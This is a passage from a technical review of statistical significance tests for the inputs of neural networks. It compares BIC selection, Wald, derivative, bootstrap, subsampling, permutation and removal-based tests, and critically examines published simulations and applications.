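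Cross-validation avoids this repetition but may lead to a poor choice of size. Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, report that it performs very poorly compared with classical tests when selecting linear models, and conclude that tests are preferable for nonlinear models too. They studied leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, so their result doesn't transfer directly to the five-fold version in the insurance analysis.

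#### Selection by the Bayesian information criterion

McInerney and Burke's own selection procedure, published in 2025, minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(n) × (number of parameters)

*A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* describes a three-stage procedure. It first chooses the number of hidden nodes with all inputs present. It then drops inputs one at a time as long as this lowers the BIC. Finally, it alternates between adding or removing a node and adding or removing an input until no change brings an improvement.

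To evaluate the procedure, they simulated networks with three hidden nodes, three relevant inputs and ten irrelevant ones. For comparison, they also ran the same search using prediction error on a separate validation set instead of the BIC. The results over 1,000 datasets were:

| Criterion | n | Irrelevant inputs kept | Correct number of nodes | Exactly the right network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 250 | 13% | 54% | 43% |
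| BIC | 500 | 4% | 95% | 85% |
| BIC | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Validation error | 250 | 55% | 28% | 1% |
| Validation error | 500 | 54% | 36% | 0% |
| Validation error | 1,000 | 47% | 46% | 0% |

Validation error is a poor guide to which inputs to remove because an irrelevant input barely harms prediction, whereas the BIC penalizes every weight. The order of the search's stages also matters. With 500 observations, choosing inputs before nodes reduced the success rate from 85% to 43%.

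Correlation between inputs made little difference. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.7, the procedure found the right network in 53%, 86% and 99% of datasets at the three sample sizes. It did worse when the outcomes did not come from a network. McInerney and Burke generated outcomes from x_1 − 0.75x_2² + 0.9x_3x_4x_5 plus noise, with five further inputs that had no effect. The procedure kept 53% of the relevant inputs with 250 observations, 78% with 500 and virtually all with 1,000. A dropped input never gets a p-value, so a reader could easily mistake its absence from the results for evidence that it has no effect.

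#### What the later test would be worth

These simulations apply no Wald test after selection, but the BIC formula allows a good guess at what would happen if they did. Removing an input removes q weights, so BIC keeps the input only if including it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than q log n. In large samples, the Wald statistic approximately equals this increase. With three hidden nodes and 500 observations, an input needs a statistic of about 18.6 to survive selection but only 7.81 to pass the group test at the 5% level. Nearly every input that survives would therefore pass the test, whether or not it has any effect.

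Among irrelevant inputs that reach the final network, the false-positive rate should therefore be close to 100%. Among all irrelevant inputs, the rate is much lower, because an input that the procedure drops can't be declared significant. The overall rate can't exceed the share of them that the procedure keeps, which was 13%, 4% and about 0% in the simulations. So the p-values after selection are not valid, but with 500 or more observations in this design, the combined procedure would seldom label an irrelevant input significant.

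Standard theory is a poor guide at 250 observations. It predicts a rate of about 0.1%, the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the BIC's threshold for that sample size, but the observed rate was 13%. The excess probably arose because the procedure often chose the wrong number of nodes and the five random starts for each candidate network did not always reach the best fit.

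For the two-node insurance network, the threshold is 2 log(1,338), or 14.4. Converting the published group p-values back into Wald statistics suggests that the BIC would drop sex and all three region columns, including the south-west (p = 0.016). The number of dependants, with a statistic of about 13.8, would be borderline. So McInerney and Burke's two methods could give different lists of relevant inputs for the same data.

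Even when the BIC is used to choose the inputs, the choice can depend on how the search is done. On 625 Airbnb listings from the Dublin area, the procedure kept three of nine inputs for modelling the price. An exhaustive search found two networks with a lower BIC, one with four inputs and the other with five. All three networks predicted about equally well on new data.

### What splitting the sample costs

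An analyst can avoid the selection problem by choosing the network on one half of the data and testing it on the other, so that the test data don't affect the choice. This works only if the analyst makes every modeling choice on the first half, including the penalty and any transformations of the inputs.

Halving the sample multiplies standard errors by about 1.41. The power of a single-weight test would fall from 80% to 51%. In the insurance network, if the weights stayed the same, the larger standard errors would raise the p-value for the south-west from 0.016 to 0.13 and for dependants from 0.001 to 0.03. Age, BMI and smoking should remain clearly significant.

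Splitting the data also makes it harder to select the right network. In the simulations, BIC chose the right network 99% of the time with 1,000 observations, 85% with 500, and 43% with 250. If selection on the first half leaves too many nodes in the network, the test on the second half still has the identifiability problem.

The result also depends on which people land in which half, and trying several splits and reporting the best would bring the selection problem back. One valid way to use all the data is to run the procedure twice, swapping the halves, and double the smaller of each input's two p-values. If selection drops an input in one run, that input counts as non-significant in that run. This recovers some of the lost power, but selection may produce different networks in the two runs, and the p-values would then refer to different models.

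### Earlier applications of the tests

McInerney and Burke remark that the group test is not used in practice. That may be fair today, but researchers were using significance tests to choose inputs and weights in the 1990s.

Anders, Korn and Schmitt (1996), in *Improving the Pricing of Options*, built networks to explain the prices of call options (rights to buy at a fixed price) on the German stock index DAX. They tested the explanatory power of several candidate inputs and obtained small networks that predicted new prices better than the Black–Scholes formula, the standard pricing model. They also checked that the networks gave plausible hedge parameters, which measure how much an option's price changes when, for example, the index moves.

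This application had unusually good checks against error. Finance theory implies that the index level and the exercise price must matter, so a test that dismissed either would have been clearly wrong. Implausible hedge parameters would also have revealed a problem. But these checks mostly catch missing inputs or effects with the wrong shape. An irrelevant input with a small weight would barely affect predictions or hedge parameters, so a false positive could have gone unnoticed. The network's better performance than Black–Scholes supports the model as a whole, but it isn't evidence that any particular p-value is correct.

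The strategies spread to other fields. *Neural network model selection for financial time series prediction* (2001) adapted Anders and Korn's framework to financial forecasting. Engineers have also combined hypothesis tests, information criteria and cross-validation to choose the inputs and size of networks that predict hourly energy use in buildings. Errors in forecasting later hours can show that such a network lacks an important input, like outdoor temperature. They are much worse at showing that an input is superfluous, for the same reason that selecting by validation error kept about half the irrelevant inputs in the simulations.

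*Statistical Significance Test for Neural Network Classification* (Rezeki, Subanar and Guritno, 2008) applies Wald tests to the iris data, a classic set of measurements of flowers from three species. It relates the test to pruning, in which engineers delete weights with low "saliency", those that can be set to zero with little increase in error. Saliency has no built-in cutoff for deciding which weights to delete, and a Wald test provides one.

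Rezeki and colleagues used a network with four inputs, three outputs and a single hidden node. Each input therefore had only one weight, so testing that weight also tested the input's whole group of weights. Using White's form of the covariance, they found all four inputs highly significant, with Wald statistics between 95 and 195. The only non-significant parameter was the intercept of one output (p = 0.14). They concluded that the test works properly.

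The data could not have contradicted that conclusion, because no input was known to be irrelevant. A test that always rejected would have given the same result on all four. The standard errors may also be unreliable, because White's theorem requires a finite optimum. One iris species is perfectly separable from the other two, so without a penalty a network of this kind can keep improving its fit by making some weights ever larger. The fitted output weights, which go as far as −39.5, may only reflect where the optimiser stopped. Adding a few columns of random numbers to the inputs and repeating the tests would have been an easy way to check the error rate.

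## Tests on the network's derivatives instead of its weights

Some tests use the network's derivative with respect to an input instead of the input-to-hidden weights. This derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes, and the null hypothesis is that it is zero everywhere. Different sets of weights can give the same function and therefore the same derivative, so the hypothesis means the same thing for each of those sets.

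For a continuous outcome, the derivative with respect to input j is

∂NN/∂x_j = Σ_k γ_k ω_jk φ_h′(s_k)

where s_k is the weighted sum entering hidden node k. For a logistic node, the slope φ_h′(s) equals φ_h(s)(1 − φ_h(s)). The usual summary is the average squared derivative over the population's inputs:

λ_j = E[(∂NN/∂x_j)²]

Squaring the derivative before averaging prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If the outcome is x² and x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the derivative 2x averages zero, but its square averages 4/3.

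### The same value for equivalent weights

The made-up network with age and smoking shows why the choice of weights doesn't matter. For the smoker one standard deviation older than average, the weighted sums are 1 and 2, where the logistic function has slopes of 0.197 and 0.105. The derivative with respect to age is

2(0.5)(0.197) + 1(−0.5)(0.105) = 0.144

Flipping the second node changes its output weight to −1 and its age weight to 0.5. Their product is still −0.5, and the activation function has the same slope at −2 as at 2, so the derivative stays at 0.144. Swapping the nodes doesn't change the derivative either, because it only reorders the terms of the sum.

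Redundant nodes don't change the derivative either. Splitting node 1, which has an output weight of 2, into two copies with output weights of 1.5 and 0.5 leaves the total contribution the same. A node with an output weight of zero contributes nothing, however large its weight from age.

λ for age is the average of the squared derivative across people. At average age, the derivative is 0.200 for smokers and 0.079 for non-smokers. If everyone were of average age and one in five smoked, λ would be 0.2(0.200²) + 0.8(0.079²) = 0.013, which corresponds to a typical slope of 0.114.

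The value depends on the input's units, so comparing inputs requires standardising them first. Inputs that can only be 0 or 1 are a bigger problem, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and these inputs can't change by a tiny amount. In the earlier example, changing smoking status swaps two nodes' values and leaves the prediction the same, but the derivative with respect to smoking is 0.29 for a non-smoker with an age value of 1. For such an input, it is better to square and average the difference between the predictions at 1 and at 0.

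### Finding the cutoff

An estimate of λ_j is positive in practically every sample, even if the input is irrelevant, so the test needs to know how large it gets by chance. Suppose that the true weights ω_j are all zero. The estimate is then approximately

λ̂_j ≈ ω̂_jᵀ M ω̂_j

where M is the average of aaᵀ and a is the vector with entries γ_k φ_h′(s_k). If the fitted weights are approximately normal, nλ̂_j behaves like a weighted sum of independent chi-square variables with one degree of freedom each. Statisticians call this a mixture of chi-squares. Its cutoff depends on the weights in the sum, which vary between datasets. With two terms, the 5% cutoff is 5.99 if both weights are 1, but 7.40 if they are 1.9 and 0.1.

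The group test's statistic, ω̂_jᵀ Σ̂_j⁻¹ ω̂_j, has the same form with a different matrix in the middle. In an ideal case the two tests even coincide. Suppose that the network is correct, the noise has constant variance σ², there is no penalty, and input j is standardised and independent of the other inputs. The slope of the prediction with respect to ω_jk is then a_k x_j, which makes Σ_j⁻¹ equal to nM/σ², and so

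W ≈ nλ̂_j / σ²

This calculation does not come from any of the papers on derivative tests. McInerney and Burke's simulations use independent inputs. The calculation implies that, in the simulation designs where the theory holds, a derivative test with the right cutoff would give nearly the same results as the group test.

The result also shows that testing derivatives instead of weights achieves little unless the test's cutoff is also justified. With redundant hidden nodes, λ_j still has a clear meaning, but the fitted weights are not approximately normal, so a cutoff from the mixture of chi-squares is no longer justified.

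### A bootstrap for the fitted network

White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, estimate the cutoff by refitting the network to resampled data. Their null hypothesis is that the best network's derivative is zero for one input or for a whole set of inputs. Palma and Sartoris (2016), in *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, set out the steps:

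1. Fit the network and add up the squared derivatives over all observations and all the inputs under test. This sum is the test statistic.
2. Draw n observations with replacement, keeping each outcome together with its inputs. Refit the network, starting from the original fitted weights.
3. Recompute the sum with the new weights. Subtract its original value, and also subtract the part of the change that is linear in the weights.
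4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times. Reject the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the results.

The subtraction in step 3 is needed because the resampled data come from the real data, where the null hypothesis may be false. It is easiest to follow with a single weight w and a statistic cw². If ŵ is the original estimate and w* the refitted one, the result is

cw*² − cŵ² − 2cŵ(w* − ŵ) = c(w* − ŵ)²

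The distance between the refitted and original weights therefore approximates how far from zero the weights would fall by chance. If the original weights were not subtracted, the bootstrap values would cluster around the observed statistic, and the test would hardly ever reject.

The same 1,000 refits can be used to test every input, and each refit is fairly quick because it starts near an optimum. But starting there also tends to keep the refits at the same peak of the likelihood. Like White's covariance formula, the bootstrap then leaves out variation between random starts. In their abstract, White and Racine describe the test's "level and power" (level means type-I error) as reasonable in a small simulation.

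#### Exchange rates

White and Racine applied their tests to foreign exchange rates, to look for predictable patterns. Palma and Sartoris did the same for the monthly exchange rate between the Brazilian real and the US dollar from 1999 to 2013. If the market is efficient in the weak sense, past changes in the rate do not help to predict the next one, so a network's derivatives with respect to past changes should all be zero. They tested all the inputs of each network jointly:

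| Past months used as inputs | Hidden nodes | Statistic | 5% cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.9 | 104.3 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 2 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 0.036 |

They concluded that the market is inefficient and that traders can make unusual profits, but their evidence doesn't firmly support this. Their preferred network, with one past month, is not significant at the 5% level, and they chose the networks using the same 179 months of data. Their table of candidate networks is also inconsistent. The network with two past months explains slightly more of the variance than the network with one, but its listed mean squared error is ten times larger. They relied on these errors to select a network, so they may have picked the wrong one. Even if the pattern is real, trading on it may not be profitable after costs.

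### Subsampling, with a correction for many inputs

Testing many inputs raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many weights does. With six independent tests of irrelevant inputs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With eight input columns in the insurance network, a p-value would have to be below 0.00625 for an input to count as significant. Age, BMI, dependants and smoking would remain significant, but the south-west column (p = 0.016) would not.

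Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the test statistics are correlated. La Rocca and Perna (2008), in *A multiple testing procedure for input variable selection in neural networks*, use a stepwise method by Romano and Wolf that takes the correlation into account. Each null hypothesis is that the best network's average squared derivative for one input is zero. The procedure is:

1. Fit the network to all n observations and compute the statistic nλ̂_j for every input.
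2. Draw many random subsamples of b observations, where b is much smaller than n. Refit the network to each subsample and recompute all the statistics, with b in place of n.
3. Record the largest statistic in each subsample. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the cutoff for every input.
4. Declare the inputs above the cutoff relevant and set them aside. Repeat step 3 with the remaining inputs until none exceeds the cutoff.

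For an irrelevant input, the statistic has roughly the same distribution in a subsample as in the full sample. For a relevant input, the statistic grows with the number of observations, so the full-sample value eventually exceeds the subsample values.

A strong input raises the first cutoff, which can keep weaker relevant inputs from exceeding it. In one simulated example, four of ten inputs were relevant. The cutoff was 1.36 in the first step, and only the strongest input, with a statistic of 4.16, exceeded it. With that input set aside, the cutoff fell to 0.50, and the other three relevant inputs passed with statistics of about 1. In the third step the cutoff fell to 0.20, and the procedure stopped because the largest statistic among the irrelevant inputs was 0.014.

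This example had 300 observations, and La Rocca and Perna used 1,000 subsamples of 100 observations each. In their 2015 chapter, they report two other designs, in which the true relationship is not a network of this kind, and the procedure again found exactly the right inputs. They show only one dataset for each design, so these results do not give an error rate.

They also summarise a larger simulation study, conducted with Giordano, in which some networks had the wrong number of hidden nodes, a case McInerney and Burke did not simulate. The procedure always found the relevant inputs when the number was right. When it was wrong, the procedure nearly always found them in samples of 400 or 600 but missed some in samples of 200. These results measure power, and the summary includes no false-positive rates. It does suggest adjusting the subsample size b to bring the familywise error rate closer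 to 5%, so the rate evidently depends on b. An analyst with real data can't observe the error rate and would have to choose b some other way.

La Rocca and Perna applied the procedure to 330 daily ozone measurements. It selected six of nine inputs, but only two in the first step. Temperature barely passed, with a statistic of 4.0 against a cutoff of 3.9. A Bayesian method for choosing network inputs had left temperature out, while four methods that do not use networks had selected it. The procedure assumes independent observations, which is doubtful for weather on consecutive days.

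### A large-sample test for growing networks

The bootstrap and subsampling tests treat the number of hidden nodes as fixed. In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, Horel and Giesecke (2020) let it grow with the sample size, so that the network can eventually approximate any sufficiently smooth relationship. Their null hypothesis is that the derivative with respect to the tested input is zero for the true regression function, rather than for the best network of a given size. A rejection is therefore evidence that the outcome depends on that input in the population, and this conclusion doesn't require assuming that q nodes are enough to represent the true function.

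The test statistic is again the average squared derivative. Horel and Giesecke prove that if the null hypothesis is true, the statistic multiplied by

(n / log n)^((p+1)/(2p+1))

converges to a distribution that they describe as a mixture of chi-squares. This flexibility has a price. With eight inputs and 100,000 observations, the multiplier is only about 120, whereas for a fixed network it is n. The theory therefore guarantees a much slower fall in the noise as data accumulate.

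The theorem requires sigmoid nodes with bounded weights, errors that are independent of the inputs, and continuous inputs that can take every combination of values within a box. It therefore doesn't cover discrete inputs, such as whether someone smokes, or noise whose variance depends on the inputs.

Horel and Giesecke compute the cutoff in two ways, neither of which refits the network for each input:

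- The series method writes the limiting distribution as an infinite sum, cuts it off, and simulates 10,000 values. The scale of the result depends on an unknown bound on how rough the true function is. They estimate the bound by adding inputs of pure noise to the network and taking the largest of their statistics. In practice, the cutoff is therefore a multiple of the largest average squared derivative among the noise inputs.
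- The discretisation method generates 500 networks with random weights and repeatedly selects one by a random draw that favours networks with larger outputs. The selected networks' average squared derivatives approximate the null distribution. The cutoff depends on how the analyst draws the random weights.

In their simulation, the outcome was

8 + x_1² + x_2x_3 + cos(x_4) + exp(x_5x_6) + 0.1x_7

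plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An eighth input had no effect. Each of 250 datasets had 100,000 observations, and the network had 25 hidden nodes. Both methods detected all seven relevant inputs every time. For the eighth input, the type-I error was 35% with the series method and 0% with discretisation. For comparison, a t-test in a linear regression detected x_7 every time but each of the other six relevant inputs in only 5% to 10% of datasets.

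Perfect power is not very impressive here, because the problem is so easy. In the dataset for which Horel and Giesecke list the test statistics, the weakest relevant input has a value of 0.0101 and the irrelevant one 0.0000042, so any cutoff in this 2,400-fold range would have separated them. The discretisation method never rejected a true null hypothesis, which Horel and Giesecke call a perfect result, but a 5% test should do so about 5% of the time. Its cutoff is therefore too high, which would reduce its power with weaker effects or less data.

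They also repeated the simulation with correlated inputs and found a type-I error of 0.4%. But the irrelevant input was uncorrelated with all the others, so the result doesn't show how the test behaves when an irrelevant input is correlated with a relevant one, which is the main danger in practice.

#### House prices

Horel and Giesecke applied the discretisation method to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The network had 68 inputs and 150 hidden nodes. At the 5% level, 64 of the inputs were significant. If no input mattered, chance would produce only three or four rejections, so multiple testing cannot explain the result. But because nearly all the inputs were significant, the size of the statistic is more informative than significance about which inputs matter most.

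The last sale price had the largest average squared derivative (1.64), followed by the land area (1.62) and the month of sale (1.34). The floor area of the house came tenth, at 0.06. This may be because the last sale price and the tax assessments already reflect floor area, so it adds little when they are held fixed.

The inputs fit the theorem's conditions poorly. The month of sale takes only 12 values, and the assessed total value appears alongside the separate values of the land and the improvements to it. If the total is the sum of those two parts, it cannot change while both stay fixed, so the derivative with respect to the total cannot be determined from any data.

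Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2020), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with several hidden layers, if the hidden curve is smooth. They report high power and few false positives in simulations. In contrast to the house-price results, only a few of about 800 candidate predictors of stock returns were significant. None of the macroeconomic predictors was significant at the 1% level.

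### Permutation tests, including one for linearity

Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, obtain the null distribution by shuffling data and retraining. Their association test has the null hypothesis that the derivative is zero for every observation:

1. Train the network and compute the average squared derivative for input j.
2. Shuffle the values of input j among the observations, leaving the outcomes and the other inputs in place.
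3. Retrain the network and recompute the average squared derivative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the original.

The test retrains the network 500 times for each input, so testing eight inputs takes 4,000 retrainings, but it requires no formula for the null distribution. It also handles imperfect training better, because early stopping and random starts affect networks trained on the original and shuffled data alike.

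Mandel and Barnett simulated 500 datasets of 500 observations for each of three kinds of relationship: linear, smooth and non-smooth. With four independent inputs and one or two hidden layers, the type-I error rate was between 2.4% and 5.6%. The network test had slightly less power than linear regression when the relationship was linear and the effects were weak. It was about as powerful as a generalised additive model for smooth curves and much more powerful for non-smooth interactions.

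The null hypothesis of a second test is that the effect of input j is linear, meaning the derivative is the same for every observation. The statistic measures how far a smooth curve fitted to the derivatives departs from their mean. To create data in which the null hypothesis is true, Mandel and Barnett fit a generalised additive model with a straight line for input j, shuffle its residuals, and add them back to the fitted values. They then retrain the network on the new outcomes, again 500 times.

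In 300 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, the linearity test rejected linearity in 5% of datasets when the effect was linear. It rejected linearity in every dataset for a quadratic or cubic effect, in 86% for a sine wave and in 94% for an absolute value. An input with no effect also counts as linear, so an analyst who finds no evidence of a curve still needs the association test.

The two applications include some useful checks. In data on 544 teenagers tested for concussion, headache and dizziness scores were associated with a total symptom score, with no sign of a curve. This is correct because the total is a sum that includes both scores. In genetic data on 2,890 people, of whom 1,760 had Parkinson's disease, the test found associations for two of three genes with suspected links to the disease, and for neither of two comparison genes linked to other conditions. Linear regression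 and a generalised additive model gave the same pattern, so finding it did not require a network.

Several of the published p-values are listed as below 0.001. All the others are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that the tests used 500 permutations, too few to establish a p-value below about 0.002.

### Conditional and unconditional association

Mandel and Barnett's association test has a conditional null hypothesis, because a derivative describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed. But shuffling an input breaks its link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome, so the cutoff is exactly right only if the input is unrelated to the outcome and to all the other inputs.

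When the real input is correlated with the others, its effect is harder to estimate than that of a shuffled copy, so the derivative fluctuates more and the cutoff is too low. In linear regression, for example, a nominal 5% test of an irrelevant input rejects in 39% of samples if the input has a correlation of 0.9 with a relevant one, and in 12% if the correlation is 0.6.

The network simulations show the same problem. Mandel and Barnett tested an irrelevant input alongside seven relevant ones, with correlations copied from the concussion data. The type-I error was 5% with independent inputs, 9% with an average absolute correlation of 0.13, and 32% with an average of 0.60. They therefore recommend the test only for nearly independent inputs. The high correlations came from the same symptom questionnaire as the headache and dizziness scores, so their application is close to the setting where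 the test fails. The test reached the right answer in that application because both inputs were relevant.

Shuffling the outcome instead preserves the correlations between inputs but removes the effects of all the inputs at once. This works for testing whether any input matters, but when testing a single input, it treats the other inputs' effects as noise. If the other inputs explain 75% of the outcome's variance in a linear regression, shuffling the outcome doubles the standard error used for the cutoff, which would reduce 80% power to 13%.

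Shuffling residuals is the best of the three for a conditional hypothesis. The analyst fits a model in which the input has no effect, shuffles that model's residuals, and adds them to its fitted values. This preserves the inputs, their correlations, and the other inputs' effects, but it assumes that the noise has the same distribution for everyone.

Racine (1997), in *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression*, uses this approach for a derivative test in kernel regression, which predicts an outcome by averaging over similar observations. He draws the residuals with replacement instead of shuffling them. To make the results more stable, he divides each statistic by a standard error from a second, nested round of resampling. With the recommended 1,000 outer and 100 inner repetitions, one test needs about 100,000 fits, which is impractical for most networks. Mandel and Barnett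 shuffle residuals in their linearity test, and doing the same in the association test would be a natural improvement.

The bootstrap and subsampling tests resample whole observations, so they also preserve the correlations between inputs.

### Comparison with the group test

The tests differ most in where their cutoffs come from and in how well simulations have checked them:

| Test | Source of the cutoff | Refits | Type-I error in simulations at the 5% level |
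|---|---|---|---|
| Group test (McInerney and Burke) | Chi-square distribution | None | 3.5% to 6.4% in five designs, 30% to 49% in the sixth |
| White and Racine | Bootstrap | 1,000 for all inputs together | Described as reasonable |
| La Rocca and Perna | Subsampling | 1,000 for all inputs together | No false positives in three example datasets |
| Horel and Giesecke | Simulated large-sample distribution | None | 35% or 0%, depending on the method |
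| Mandel and Barnett, association | Shuffling the input | 500 for each input | 2.4% to 5.6% with independent inputs, 9% and 32% with correlated ones |

The bootstrap and subsampling tests do not need an estimated covariance matrix. They also allow for a network with the wrong shape and for noise whose variance depends on the inputs, as the group test would with White's covariance formula. But they rely on White's theorem, so redundant hidden nodes undermine them too. Horel and Giesecke's test does not use that theorem or assume a correct network, but their own theorem assumes the noise does not depend on the inputs. Mandel and Barnett's test does not rely on large-sample theory, but it requires inputs that are almost unrelated to each other.

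No study appears to have run the group test and a derivative test on the same simulated data. The comparison would be most informative on the McInerney and Burke simulation design in which the group test fails and its standard errors are far too small. A bootstrap that starts each refit from the fitted weights might also understate the uncertainty, because the refits could stay near one peak. Retraining from random starts on shuffled residuals would probably do better, because the null distribution would then include fits with a spare node.

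### Newer tests

The developers of the large-sample test have since published a test that does not use derivatives. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) replaces an input's value with a reference value, such as its average, and measures how much the predictions for held-out data get worse. The test gives exact p-values in samples of any size and requires no retraining. According to *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026), most test statistics for this problem are now differences in importance scores, such as the difference in prediction error with and without an input's information.

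In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) place a matrix B between the inputs and a deep network, so that the network receives weighted sums of the inputs. A penalty pushes whole rows and columns of B to zero, and a column of zeros removes an input. Their theory still requires estimates of the function's derivatives, so they replace the rectified linear unit with a smoother version that squares its output or raises it to a higher power. In simulations, they report near-perfect power for relevant inputs and type-I error at the nominal level.

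Tan and colleagues write that no existing method for deep networks tests individual inputs, but Fallahgoul and colleagues and Mandel and Barnett had already done so. The approach of Tan and colleagues partly uses the idea behind the group test, because column j of B is the group of weights leaving input j. Unlike the group test, it first uses a penalty to remove unnecessary rows, inputs and network weights, which is meant to eliminate the redundancy that makes weights hard to test.

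## Tests that remove an input or add a decoy

If an input carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack, predictions should get worse without it. A removal test measures how much worse they get, and the null hypothesis is that they get no worse. Knockoff methods instead keep every input, pair each one with a synthetic decoy, and select the inputs that are clearly more important to the network's predictions than their decoys.

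Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define an input's importance as the performance that the best possible predictor loses when it has to ignore that input. With squared error, the importance of input j is

ψ_j = E[(y − E(y | the other inputs))²] − E[(y − E(y | all inputs))²]

This is zero exactly when the outcome does not depend on input j in the population, so the null hypothesis does not refer to weights or hidden nodes. Williamson and colleagues allow other measures of performance, but the choice of measure affects the null hypothesis. For example, if an input raises some patients' risk from 60% to 90% and has no other effect, the more likely outcome is the same at both levels of risk. Removing the input then does not reduce classification accuracy, even though the outcome depends on it.

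### Why removal needs a second fit

Setting an input to its average for everyone, without refitting the network, overstates that input's importance when it is correlated with other inputs. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) use a linear model to show why in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*. Suppose that y = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 plus noise, both inputs have variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. Fixing x_1 at its average raises the squared error by β_1²σ². A model refitted without x_1 can partly replace it with x_2, so the error rises by only β_1²(1 − ρ²)σ², which is the true importance. At a correlation of 0.9, the estimate without refitting is about five times the true importance.

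The gap between substituting average values and refitting can be larger in a network. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* reports how important the bottom half of an image is for telling a handwritten 8 from a 9. Substituting average pixel values gave an importance estimate of 1.050, and refitting gave 0.075.

Refitting is accurate but slow, because p inputs require p + 1 networks. The insurance data, with eight input columns, would need nine.

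### Why the statistic misbehaves at the null

Importance cannot be negative, so the null hypothesis puts it at its lowest possible value, where it is flat, like the square of a number near zero. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, illustrate the problem by testing whether an outcome has a mean of zero. The full model predicts the average of the training data, and the reduced model predicts 0. On test data, the estimated importance is

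2 × (test average) × (training average) − (training average)²

If the true mean is zero, both averages are of order 1/√n, so the estimate is only of order 1/n. The usual normal approximation describes variation of order 1/√n, which the estimate does not have under the null hypothesis.

The estimated standard error shrinks too, so the ratio of the two does not follow a standard normal distribution. Chen and colleagues do not derive the ratio's distribution, but when the training and test samples are the same size, it is that of Z − |Z′|/2, where Z and Z′ are independent standard normal variables. A one-sided test at the 5% level would reject in about 2.5% of samples.

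That test is too cautious, but testing a network can also produce false positives. If the optimiser does slightly worse when the network is refitted without an input, that input seems to have helped, and a small standard error can make even a tiny difference significant. Collecting more test data makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard error without improving the refit. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) therefore limits the size of the test sample relative to the training sample. It also offers a version that scores the two fits on separate halves of the test data.

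Williamson and colleagues also evaluate the two fits on separate test observations. The fits' losses then no longer cancel, so their difference is approximately normal even under the null hypothesis. This greatly reduces power. With 1,000 test observations and normal noise, removing an input would have to increase the mean squared error by about 25% for the test to detect it in 80% of samples. A t-test in a correctly specified linear regression on the same 1,000 observations needs an increase of only 0.8%.

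Chen and colleagues recover some of this power by letting the two test sets overlap. In the same example, an 80% overlap reduces the standard error at the null from 0.089 to 0.031 (in units of the noise variance). A complete overlap would bring back the original problem. Other researchers add artificial noise to the statistic or widen its standard error, but Chen and colleagues note that the amount of noise is a matter of judgement.

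### LazyVI, a cheaper refit

Gao and colleagues avoid most of the cost of refitting with a method called LazyVI:

1. Fit the network to the training data with all inputs.
2. Set input j to its average for everyone and record the network's prediction errors.
3. Regress these errors on the slopes of the prediction with respect to each weight, using a ridge penalty. The regression coefficients are the changes to make to the weights.
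4. Add the changes, then compare the adjusted network with the original on test data.

Step 3 treats the network as linear in its weights, which is reasonable if the reduced network's weights are close to those of the original network. In a simulation with four inputs and 1,000 observations, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds and refitting took 7.5 seconds. Both gave confidence intervals with about the right coverage.

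The July 2026 study of yes-or-no outcomes replaces the regression in step 3 with a penalised logistic regression. Its simulations used 5,000 observations of ten independent standard normal inputs, of which x_10 had no effect. The network had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes. In one design the log-odds of a "yes" were linear in the inputs, and in the other they included squares, a sine, a cosine and an interaction. The comparison methods were logistic regression and dnn-inference, a software package for the tests in *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner*.

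| Relationship | Result | LazyVI | Logistic regression | dnn-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Type-I error | 5.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Linear | Power, nine relevant inputs | 100% | 100% | 74% to 98% |
| Nonlinear | Type-I error | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Nonlinear | Power, nine relevant inputs | 96% to 100% | 3% to 100% | 2% to 85% |

Logistic regression missed x_2, x_6 and x_9 because it fits only linear effects, and the effects of these inputs depend on their size but not their sign. LazyVI found them almost every time.

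These error rates are good, but the study's theory does not explain them. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) gives the large-sample variance of LazyVI's estimate as the variance of e² − e_−j², where e and e_−j are the best predictors' errors with and without the input. Under the null hypothesis the two errors are identical, so this variance is zero. The July 2026 study separates training from test data, as Williamson and colleagues do, but it scores both fits on the same test observations, so the variance is still zero under the null.

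The theory also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, which is about 8 at 5,000 observations, while the simulated network had about 3,000 weights. The condition sets no exact limit at a given sample size, but the simulation is plainly far from the setting the theorem describes. The evidence for the test's validity is therefore the error rate for one irrelevant input, independent of all the others, at one sample size.

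The approximation can also be noticeably worse than a true refit. For the bottom half of the digit images, LazyVI's importance estimate was 1.7 times the refitted one, though for a smaller region in the middle of the digit, the two estimates were nearly equal. LazyVI also may not save time. A final LazyVI fit took about 4.5 seconds on these images, compared with 11 to 25 for a refit, but choosing the ridge penalty took another 30 fits.

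### False discovery rate and type-I error

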